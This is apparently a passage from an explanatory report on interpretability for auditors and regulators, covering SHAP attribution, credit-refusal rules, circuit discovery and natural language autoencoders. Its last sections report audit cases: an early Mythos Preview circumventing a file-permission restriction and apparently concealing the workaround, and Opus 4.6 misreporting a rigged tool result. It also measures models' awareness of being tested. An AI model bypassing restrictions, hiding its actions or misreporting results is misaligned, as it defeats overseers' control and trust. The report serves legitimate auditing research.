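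Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

These are older results on small models, and disagreement alone doesn't prove that any method is wrong. LIME and SHAP can both be right about the applicant with two debts, because they measure different things. But the lender has to give a reason in the letter, and an auditor who gets a different answer from another method can't conclude that the letter is false.

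### What attribution cannot settle

Agreeing on one method would not solve everything. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) examines methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, as SHAP is. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average baseline score. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each factor, a factor's share depends only on its own term.

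Suppose someone sees the shares and tries to predict how the model would respond to a changed application. The paper proves that one can't conclude that this person does better than random guessing without strong assumptions about the data or the way the model learns. The result holds for any class of models with a modest amount of variety. An example with a single factor gives the idea:

| Missed payments | Score in model A | Score in model B |
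|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |

For an applicant with three missed payments and a baseline of zero, the share is 6 in both models. One fewer missed payment would lower his score in model A and raise it in model B, but the share doesn't show which model is scoring him. The same limit applies to *recourse*, which is advice on what an applicant could change to get a better result.

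Extra assumptions can make the attribution more informative. For example, if the lender uses only models in which the score never falls as missed payments rise, model B is impossible. An auditor can check such a rule on the model itself.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated factors can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is complete if it decides the order of every pair. Suppose income and length of employment almost always rise together. Two equally accurate models could then differ in that one relies mainly on income and the other mainly on length of employment. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and length of employment first for the other, while a stable ranking has to give the same order for both.

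This does little harm for a single refusal, because the lender only has to explain the model that made the decision, not an equally good alternative. The theorem matters much more to an auditor who compares reasons over time. If "income" replaces "length of employment" as the most common reason for refusal, the lender may simply have retrained its model on similar data. The auditor could give up completeness and report the two factors as a pair, much as she might report a group of SAE features when the individual ones don't recur.

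### When the lender has an interest in the answer

The discussion so far has left out the lender's motive to prefer some explanations over others. The applicant may complain or sue, and the lender usually picks the method. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanations produced after the decision can't be relied on in this situation. Even within the limited data the model uses, no uniquely correct explanation exists to compare them with. The lender can therefore produce explanations that neither the applicant nor an examiner can contest, without having to manipulate a particular method.

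With the risk score, a lender that wants to keep attention off debts only has to choose the baseline with one debt and no missed payments, and every number in its report will still be correct.

Lenders can have a strong incentive to hide a factor. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the US Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. A lender that relies on rent records might prefer an explanation that ranks them only fifth among the factors.

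One reply is to fix the baseline in advance. The lender then can't choose a new one for each case, though it could still pick the baseline that suits it best over all its refusals. A regulator could guard against this by setting the baseline itself, or at least by making the lender register its choice before the first decision. For a refusal, applicants who were only just approved seem the most natural comparison, since the refused applicant presumably wants to know what separates him from them.

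Another is to let the auditor repeat the calculation with baselines and methods that the lender didn't pick, and see which reasons remain. In the risk-score example, neither factor ranks first every time, so she should report that debts and missed payments raised the score together. Repeating the calculation requires access to the model, which an applicant's lawyer probably won't have. An auditor working for one side may also have preferences of her own.

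The third reply, testing by intervention, is the most convincing. Suppose the lender refuses every application with a score of 4 or more. Removing one of the applicant's debts lowers his score to 3, and he gets the loan. Removing one missed payment lowers it only to 4, so he is still refused. These results don't depend on a baseline, and any auditor with access can reproduce them. They also show that a large share can be misleading, because knowing that missed payments make up three quarters of the score doesn't reveal which small change would have been enough. The lender could still report only convenient interventions, so the auditor should decide which changes to test.

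*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model itself so that different explanation methods agree, and developers can control how much disagreement remains. This would spare lenders some contradictory explanations. It would help an auditor only if methods that agree are also more likely to be right, which newer evidence on SAE features gives reason to doubt.

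### The standard reasons in Regulation B

US credit law combines a shared vocabulary with per-case explanation. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, includes sample forms in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. These contain a checklist of 23 standard reasons, such as "Length of employment", "Bankruptcy" and "No credit file", and a line for other reasons. If many lenders use the same wording, a regulator can count reasons across lenders and years.

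But a lender must not tick the closest reason if it isn't the one that applied. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must give the reason as "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references", either by adding it to the form or by writing it on the line for other reasons. This avoids the gaps of a fixed dictionary, but reasons in a lender's own words are harder to compare.

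CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, effectively requires explanations to be faithful. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment. If an application passes automatic scoring but an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from the employee's review, so the lender can't give a plausible reason from the scoring instead. Repeating the key factors behind a credit score that the lender obtained from elsewhere is also not enough.

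The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence", for example, without saying that it was too short. The comments set no fixed number of reasons but advise that more than four are unlikely to help. The attribution method therefore matters little for a model with only two factors, since the lender can list both, but for a model with hundreds it determines which four the applicant sees.

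Regulation B does not settle on one method. For a scoring system, the comments accept a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, a comparison with all applicants, or any method that gives substantially similar results to either. These two baselines can disagree. Suppose the pass mark is 75 points and an applicant scores 50:

| Factor | Applicant | Average near pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
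|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| Credit history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 25 |

Income is the main reason by the first comparison and credit history by the second. When a score is a sum of points, these shortfalls are the same size as the Shapley values computed with the comparison group as the baseline. The rule therefore lets a lender use either comparison, which is the same choice that flipped the reasons in the risk-score example. The CFPB's archived post *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models* presented the flexibility of these rules as an advantage for lenders that use AI. It is less of an advantage for an auditor, who needs to know which comparison the lender used before she can repeat its calculation.

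These provisions have outlasted amendments to Regulation B that the CFPB finalized in April 2026 and that took effect on 21 July. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the three main changes were to remove provisions that supported claims about policies with unequal effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict certain special credit programs. None of the three concerns the reasons for a refusal. Two organisations challenged the amendments in court on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), an announcement for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. The appendix's instructions on bank references were still on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, after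 its update check on 24 August.

On 12 May 2025, however, the CFPB withdrew its two policy statements on applying these rules to AI (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The 2022 statement barred lenders from using an algorithm so complex that they couldn't give specific and accurate reasons. It added in a note that lenders using explanations produced after the decision must be able to validate them. The 2023 statement, *Adverse action notification requirements*, warned lenders using AI not to rely on the sample checklist when its reasons were inaccurate.

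Much of this guidance only restated the regulation and its comments, which still require specific and accurate reasons. The loss of the note on validation matters more, because it stated directly that an attribution is an approximation lenders have to check. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) mentions a new "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026, but the description closely resembles the withdrawn 2022 statement, so a lender should confirm with the CFPB that the circular exists before relying on it.

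### Attribution over SAE features

An investigator can also apply SHAP to the features of an SAE, which explains one output in terms that she can reuse for other outputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested in October whether such explanations are faithful.

The researchers ran GPT-2 on sentences from film reviews and recorded how strongly each of 32,768 SAE features activated at layer 7. They used these values to train two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They then used SHAP to divide each classifier's output among the features. To check the results, they changed individual features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

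For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient methods ranked the features fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But in a test on 116 features, none of the three rankings correlated above 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and none reliably predicted the direction of those effects. Training a model until its explainers agree could therefore make them agree on a wrong answer.

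Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared two ways of using SHAP. Per-case attribution used the SHAP values for the individual sentence, and averaged attribution used the mean values over 2,000 sentences. For each of 100 sentences, they deleted the top 20 features from each method one at a time and measured the effect of each deletion. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's values and the measured effects. "Importance" refers to the size of the effect, and "direction" also takes its sign into account.

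| Classifier and measure | Per-case, all features | Averaged, all features | Per-case, active only | Averaged, active only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, importance | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Neural network, importance | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Linear, direction | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network, direction | 0.10 | −0.24 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

With all features included, per-case attribution did much better on both measures. But many features that are important on average are inactive in a given sentence, and deleting an inactive feature changes nothing, so the averaged list lost points for predicting effects that could not occur. When the researchers kept only the active features, the per-case advantage on importance was no longer statistically significant for the linear classifier, and for the neural network the averaged values did better.

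The per-case values kept their advantage on direction, so averaging loses information about whether a feature pushes a given sentence towards "wonderful" or "awful". But the per-case correlations are only 0.14 and 0.09, and the gap is wide mostly because the averaged values tended to point the wrong way.

SHAP explained the classifiers, while the interventions measured GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this deliberately, since people want such explanations to be about the language model. But a feature can help a classifier recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 never uses it to choose the next word, so some of the mismatch may come from the classifiers rather than from SHAP. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one task.

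In a final test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. SHAP identified the affected features with a score of 0.79 (chance is 0.5) when they added a clause expressing an opinion, but only 0.52 when they removed the word that carried the opinion. This is a serious weakness when investigating an incident that may have happened because something was missing from the prompt.

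With at most 40 candidate features per sentence, she can delete each one individually and report the measured effects, using SHAP only to list the candidates. She should also delete them in groups, because Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that removing a word shifts many features slightly, in which case no single deletion would reveal the cause.

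## Turning a circuit into a statement for a regulator

A list of influential factors may satisfy a loan applicant, but a regulator may want to know how the model works. EU law, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers the system's general logic. A circuit, the subset of a model's connections that carries out one behaviour, is an obvious thing to include. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts using the same software on the same model would file compatible statements.

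### How analysts find a circuit

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the name-completion task, in which the model should finish "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The analyst starts by drawing the model as a graph. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and one MLP, which processes each word separately. Every component can read what earlier ones wrote, and each such route is an *edge*. Counting layers from *b* = 0, a layer has 1 + 13*b* possible sources before it: the input text and 13 components for each earlier layer. Each head reads through three separate inputs, and the MLP also reads from the 12 heads in its own layer:

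edges into the heads of layer *b* = 12 × 3 × (1 + 13*b*)

edges into the MLP of layer *b* = (1 + 13*b*) + 12

Over all 12 layers, this gives 31,320 edges into heads and 1,014 into MLPs. The final output adds 157, for a total of 32,491.

Next, the analyst writes a *corrupted* version of each prompt, for example with different names, so that the right answer no longer follows from the text. She runs the model on both versions. She then runs it on the original again, but makes one edge carry the value it had on the corrupted prompt:

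edge score = output with the corrupted edge − normal output

The output might be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If corrupting one edge reduces this difference from 4 to 1, the edge's score is −3. The analyst averages each edge's scores over many prompts and keeps the edges whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value.

As Méloux, Portet and Peyrard explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), exact scoring takes two runs for each edge on each prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts. Most analysts therefore estimate the scores. The basic shortcut, *edge attribution patching*, multiplies the change in an edge's value by how fast the output responds to a small change in that value.

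### 7,561 circuits for one task

Mahale varied seven of the choices an analyst has to make: the scoring method, what replaces an edge's normal value, how to corrupt the prompts, the metric used to evaluate the circuit, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, and the seed used to select them. Every setting came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before running it. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, leaving 7,561.

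A fixed program, not a language model, turned each circuit into a structured statement. The program recorded whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed.

Mahale compared the circuits by their overlap, also known as the *Jaccard index*, and the statements by their *flip rate*, the probability that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different statements:

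overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

*N* is the number of analyses, *n* is the number that led to a particular statement, and the sum is over all statements. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or one third. If six out of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late layers, the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53 percent.

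The circuits overlapped by a median of 4 percent and an average of 14 percent. This is about 45 times the overlap expected by chance at the median circuit size, but chance overlap is tiny in such a large graph. The statements differed in 73 percent of pairs. The most common statement, from 41 percent of the analyses, described a distributed circuit in early layers. The second most common, from 28 percent, contradicted it by describing a sparse circuit in late layers.

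Standardising any one of the seven choices helped only a little:

| What the analyses had in common | Flip rate |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Replacement for an edge's value | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |

The choice of replacement value and the corruption method together explained 79 percent of the variation in circuit size. The metric explained under 1 percent, yet it had the largest effect on the statements. A regulator that judged by circuit size could easily standardise the first two and overlook the metric.

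Mahale proposes that a company should file a statement only if it accounts for at least 80 percent of the defensible analyses, or 90 or 95 percent under stricter versions of the rule. None of the statements in this study reached 80 percent. Even the simplest version for a person affected by a decision, which had only two possible answers, reached 73 percent.

Under this rule, a regulator doesn't need to decide which setting is correct. But the company declares which settings count as defensible, so it could leave out those that give conflicting results, much as a lender could choose a convenient baseline. A regulator could instead prescribe every setting, down to the prompts. Auditors would then agree, but their agreement wouldn't show that the prescribed method finds the right circuit.

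### Circuit size

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statement flip rate fell to 0.2746. Random circuits of the same sizes had a rate of 0.4230, so Mahale stresses that the circuits do carry information. When Mahale also removed size from the statement, the rate was still 0.2706, so the analyses often disagreed about where in the model the behaviour was.

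The 0.2746 rate is mostly an average over the smallest and largest circuits. Slightly more than half of the pairs are circuits of 10 edges, whose statements differed 45 percent of the time. Another 36 percent are circuits of 10,000 edges, which all led to the same statement. For circuits of 20 to 2,000 edges, the rate ranged from 34 to 58 percent.

Neither the smallest nor the largest circuits would be much use to a regulator. The smallest were right only about half the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names, and an analyst who checked this would probably not file one. The largest were right about 95 percent of the time, but a circuit of 10,000 edges contains almost a third of the graph, so calling it "distributed" adds little information. The overall flip rate of 73 percent therefore overstates how much careful analysts would disagree, although the results for medium-sized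 circuits are still poor.

Mahale studied one model and one task, and made no claim about larger models. A replication on Pythia 160M was planned but had not been run when the paper came out in August.

### Different edges, same function

Two circuits could share few edges and still do the same work. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found this in five Pythia models on a copying task, where the model sees "A B C D ... A B C" and should continue with "D". They used one discovery method and varied how common the prompt words were. The resulting 75 circuits looked specialised for rare or common words, but edges found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most word groups shared recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

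Their explanation is that a model often has several routes to the same result, and a method that prunes edges has to keep just one. Small differences in the prompts can change which one it keeps. As a control, they trained small models to use two different mechanisms for two kinds of prompt, and their tests detected the difference.

If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable in this way, the contradictory statements would be alternative descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits succeeded and failed on the same prompts. They agreed on 60 percent of prompts, but two circuits that are each right 90 percent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on 82 percent by luck alone (0.9² + 0.1²). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

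kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015, so they were not interchangeable. The score is weaker evidence of this for the largest circuits, which agreed on 92 percent of prompts, because it means only that their few mistakes fell on different prompts.

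The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the prompts and Mahale mostly changed the method. Both give an auditor reason not to judge circuits by their edges alone. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) adds evidence from circuits found for variants of the same task, each tested on the other variants. Pairs in which each circuit worked on the other's variant had a median overlap of 0.54, barely higher than the 0.45 for pairs in which neither did.

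An auditor also has to check which connections the functional test leaves active. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, including ones the analyst didn't select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Where the variation comes from

Méloux and colleagues found similar variation on a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They varied many settings at once and obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the analyses narrowed the search to a small part of the model. But only 231 edges appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits. They report that seven appeared in more than 80 percent, but their list of the most frequent edges has only four above 80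 percent and seven above 70 percent.

Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Even with exact scoring, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its average. With the gradient shortcut, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. But for a single prompt and a single corrupted version, an edge's effect is a fixed number that an analyst can compute exactly. This favours the investigator, who doesn't have to average because she is explaining only one event, though she still has to choose the corrupted version.

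When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts and kept the method fixed, the average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Circuits from the newer Llama 3.2 1B models were generally less stable than those from GPT-2, but many of them were also poor. On the name task, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model about two thirds of the time. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

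Other studies with a fixed method have had better results. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits from three seeds and different sets of examples overlapped by 0.8 to 1. *CircuitSteer* (2026) combined the features in each circuit into a steering direction. When the researchers resampled the examples, the circuits' edges overlapped by only 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on another, but the directions had average cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90. Here too, reporting a group may be safer than reporting its individual members.

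### Better scores and certificates

Estimating the scores more accurately can reduce the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) replaces the usual average slope with a more careful sum. Suppose the analyst moves from the corrupted prompt to the original in two steps. An edge's value rises by 1 in the first step, when each unit of increase adds 4 to the output, and by 9 in the second, when further increases add nothing. The edge's true contribution is 1 × 4 + 9 × 0 = 4.

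Usual estimate: total change × average slope = 10 × 2 = 20

Their estimate: (1 × 4) + (9 × 0) = 4

Across four models and three tasks, the new method's circuits overlapped under resampling at least about as much as the usual method's. But the new method didn't help when the wording changed. For GPT-2 on subject–verb agreement, the prompt templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. This fits the earlier finding of prompt-specific circuits on the name task, and Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. In one case, they changed a circuit in a way that should have encouraged plural verbs, but on a different prompt the change encouraged singular ones. A company that files a circuit should therefore say which wordings the circuit covers.

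In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a formal guarantee that a circuit is robust to changes in the prompts. Their method deletes each prompt with a fixed probability, finds a circuit from the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. An edge enters the certified circuit only if it appears in a large majority of these circuits. The method excludes edges that almost never appear and leaves the rest undecided.

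For GPT-2 on the name task, the dataset had 100 prompts, the deletion probability *p* was 0.95, and an edge needed a share τ of more than 0.90 of the votes. The number of prompts that someone can add, remove or replace is then:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down = log 0.6 / log 0.95, rounded down = 9

To see why, suppose someone replaces nine prompts. The random deletions remove all nine in 0.95⁹, or 63 percent, of the runs, so the replacement can change at most 37 percent of the votes. An edge with 90 percent of the votes keeps at least 53 percent, which is still a majority.

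Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged by up to *r* edits, but their proof guarantees, with 99.9 percent confidence, only that a majority for including an edge will not become a majority against it. The method requires 90 percent support to include an edge. If another auditor repeated the whole procedure with nine different prompts, support for an edge could fall to 60 percent, and the edge would drop out of her circuit.

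On the name task, the certified circuit was as accurate as the ordinary one, with 58 percent fewer edges. For an image classifier, circuits from 40 runs with different seeds had a mean overlap of 0.973. But all 40 runs used the same images and discovery method, and each had already combined 1,000 circuits, so the overlap mainly shows that the voting procedure is consistent.

A certificate doesn't establish that the circuit is faithful, and it doesn't cover a different metric, scoring method or version of the model. In Mahale's experiment, fixing the seed that selected the prompts reduced the flip rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the metric reduced it by 14 points. The certificate therefore protects against a source of variation that had little effect in that experiment. It would be more useful once a regulator had prescribed the rest of the method.

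### A graph for one prompt

A task circuit describes what a model usually does on a set of prompts. Someone who wants to know why the model produced one output needs an attribution graph, like the one for the "DAG" acronym. The nodes in an attribution graph are usually features instead of whole heads and MLPs.

To build one, the analyst replaces each MLP with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can add to the output of their own layer and all later ones. She freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors at the values they had on this prompt, and adds the error nodes. With these parts frozen, a feature's influence on later features becomes a matter of multiplication and addition. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the weight of the edge between two features as:

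edge weight = Σ f(s) · J(s) · g

Here *f(s)* is the direction the earlier feature writes at layer *s*, *J(s)* describes how the frozen model carries it forward, and *g* is the direction the later feature reads. The sum covers every layer at which the earlier feature writes. Suppose it writes (2, 0) at only one layer, the frozen model turns this into (1, 1), and the later feature reads along (3, 1). The edge's weight is then (1 × 3) + (1 × 1) = 4.

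The analyst traces these weights back from the output and prunes the graph. Palit and colleagues kept the features that together explained 80 percent of the effect on the output and the edges that explained 95 percent of what remained.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the error nodes guarantee an exact match with the original model on this prompt. A harder test is to run the model on the transcoder's reconstructions alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the most likely next token in this test matches the original model's on only about half of prompts.

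An attribution graph avoids the variation that comes from averaging over prompts. It still depends on the transcoder and the pruning thresholds, so an investigator should vary both before relying on a path.

### A core that recurs across prompts

In August 2026, Palit and colleagues compared attribution graphs for many prompts. Their graphs explained the score of a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's activations, rather than the model's choice of next token. The next token may not show which concepts the model recognised, since a model might recognise a toxic quotation in a harassment report and still continue with a harmless word like "removed".

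One study used 100 prompts for each of four concepts (toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness) in Gemma 2 2B. The graphs shared a core across prompts but varied at the periphery. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

A random feature is a weak comparison, because most features in a large dictionary are rarely active. The core features also don't always represent the concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 graphs but was about equally active for positive and negative reviews, so it probably identified the text as a film review. Several of the best truthfulness features appeared in only 14 to 21 graphs.

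Still, the result suggests a way to combine the two approaches, since all the graphs use features from the same transcoder. An auditor could track the core features across versions of the model, and an investigator could use them to navigate the graph of an incident.

She would need to build that graph for the output as well as for the concept. When Palit and colleagues deleted the features that appeared only in the toxicity graphs, the probe's score fell by more than half, but the model's next token never changed. Deleting the features that appeared only in the next-token graphs changed that token every time but barely changed the probe's score. A core of toxicity features could therefore help establish that the model had recognised toxic text, but not why it wrote what it did. The features that make an incident unusual are also likely to be at the periphery, where the graphs have least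 in common.

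## Reading single transcripts before a model's release

An attribution graph can contain only features that its transcoder has learned. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, its researchers also used a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which has no list of features and instead turns one activation into a few short paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the NLA works and what it contributed to both audits.

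### How an NLA learns to describe activations

An NLA consists of two language models, both copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted where one of the words would normally go, and writes an explanation. The *activation reconstructor*, a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from, reads only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. Training makes the following loss small for the pair:

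loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is the verbalizer's explanation of it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to reproduce *h* from *z*. The researchers scale every activation to length one. Suppose *h* is (0.6, 0.8). The error is 0.08 if the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) and 0.8 if it produces (1, 0). The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error, so it becomes more likely to write explanations that give smaller errors. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations at the same time.

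This loss doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. Plain copies of the model write nonsense at first, so the researchers gave both the verbalizer and the reconstructor a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. An NLA typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance after the warm start, and joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for moving too far from the verbalizer's earlier style helps keep the text readable.

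The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation it is applied to, so in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens it is practical only for selected passages, not every token. Anthropic monitored SAE features, by contrast, throughout training.

### What free text gains and gives up

The verbalizer can combine ordinary words into new descriptions, so it can express concepts that a fixed dictionary lacks. This let Anthropic find the references to a grader in Mythos Preview that its SAE had missed.

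These explanations are harder to compare than features from a shared vocabulary. The verbalizer samples its words, so two explanations of the same activation can differ, and there are no feature numbers to match between reports. Anyone who wants to count something across transcripts has to decide which wordings mean the same thing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked transcripts for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They took 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript, had a language model grade the explanation for each token, and flagged the transcript if any explanation indicated awareness. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 explanations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate of 26 percent on a well-known programming benchmark and under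 1 percent on real conversations.

These rates depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If a kind of transcript has a 4 percent chance of being flagged when they read 50 tokens, it has about an 8 percent chance when they read 100, assuming the tokens are independent. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead read the colon after "Assistant" at the start of each turn, and it found spoken or unspoken awareness in 7.6 percent of the turns in its automated audits. The 26 and 7.6 percent figures don't show that the newer model was less aware of being tested, because the tests, units and verbalizers were all different. An auditor could standardize all of these in advance, but she would then be using a shared vocabulary of one concept.

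The verbalizer carries over to new versions of a model better than its wording does. Anthropic trained the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 from an early snapshot and still found it useful on later ones. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on twelve altered copies of four models, each trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. Verbalizers trained on the original models produced the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between the altered and the original activations, and recovered the secret word for most such models. An auditor can use an NLA to describe what an update changed, though she still has to interpret the text it produces.

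### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had written entirely in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room.

The explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the obvious possible cause of the Russian answer, appeared. At the word "next", the verbalizer wrote that "the text opens with Russian", and at "sitting" it described broken English that was probably translated from Russian. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, an SAE feature for Russia also became active at "next". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

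Taken literally, the explanation at "next" is false, because the text opens in English. An auditor who discarded every explanation containing a false statement would have lost the best clue.

The researchers then searched the explanations of five transcripts for language names. In each transcript, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The verbalizer was therefore not just mentioning foreign languages indiscriminately.

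The model seemed to give undue weight to slight cues about the user's "real" language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that it had learned this from faulty training examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found training data of this kind.

That discovery is the strongest evidence in the case, because anyone with access to the data can check it without trusting an NLA. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether they were the whole cause.

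### A tool that returned 492

Anthropic's automated tests also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the results of its tools. In one test, a user gave it a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. An initial analysis found SAE features for deception, so the researchers considered whether the model was deceiving the user on purpose.

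The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and went back to that answer in its reply. References to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, not on the tokens before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

They checked this account with an attribution graph, which contained two competing paths. One started from an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output, and the other from an "ends in 91" feature that was already active while the model read the question. The path from the question had the stronger influence, which is good evidence that the model relied on its own earlier calculation.

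The graph provides much less evidence about intent. The view that the model had no plan to deceive is based partly on the absence of such a plan from the explanations, which is weak evidence. In a different test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but this suspicion didn't appear in the explanations for the neighbouring tokens.

Anthropic's two accounts also give the steps in different orders. In the February system card, the graph supplies the harmless explanation, and the researchers then apply the verbalizer to the tokens after the answer. In the May paper, the NLA supplies the hypothesis and the graph confirms it. An auditor should record which came first, because a graph drawn afterwards can test the NLA's explanations, while one drawn beforehand may influence how people read them.

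### Checking a stated reason

In one episode from internal use, an early version of Mythos Preview had to edit files that it lacked permission to change. It found a way around the restriction and designed the workaround to disable itself afterwards. In a code comment, it justified this last step as a way to keep later comparisons between files clean. Anthropic calls this justification technically plausible.

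The researchers compared the stated reason with the model's internals. While the model ran the cleanup, SAE features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was also active while the model wrote the line that triggered the workaround.

An auditor can look up the named features in other transcripts, while the verbalizer's text connected concealment to this particular step. The two tools' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because both read the activations of the same model. Both might also respond to code that merely resembles code written to hide something. Anthropic reports no intervention on this transcript, so the evidence suggests that the stated reason is incomplete but does not prove that the model disabled the workaround to avoid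 detection. Anthropic did not see this kind of cover-up in the model's final version.

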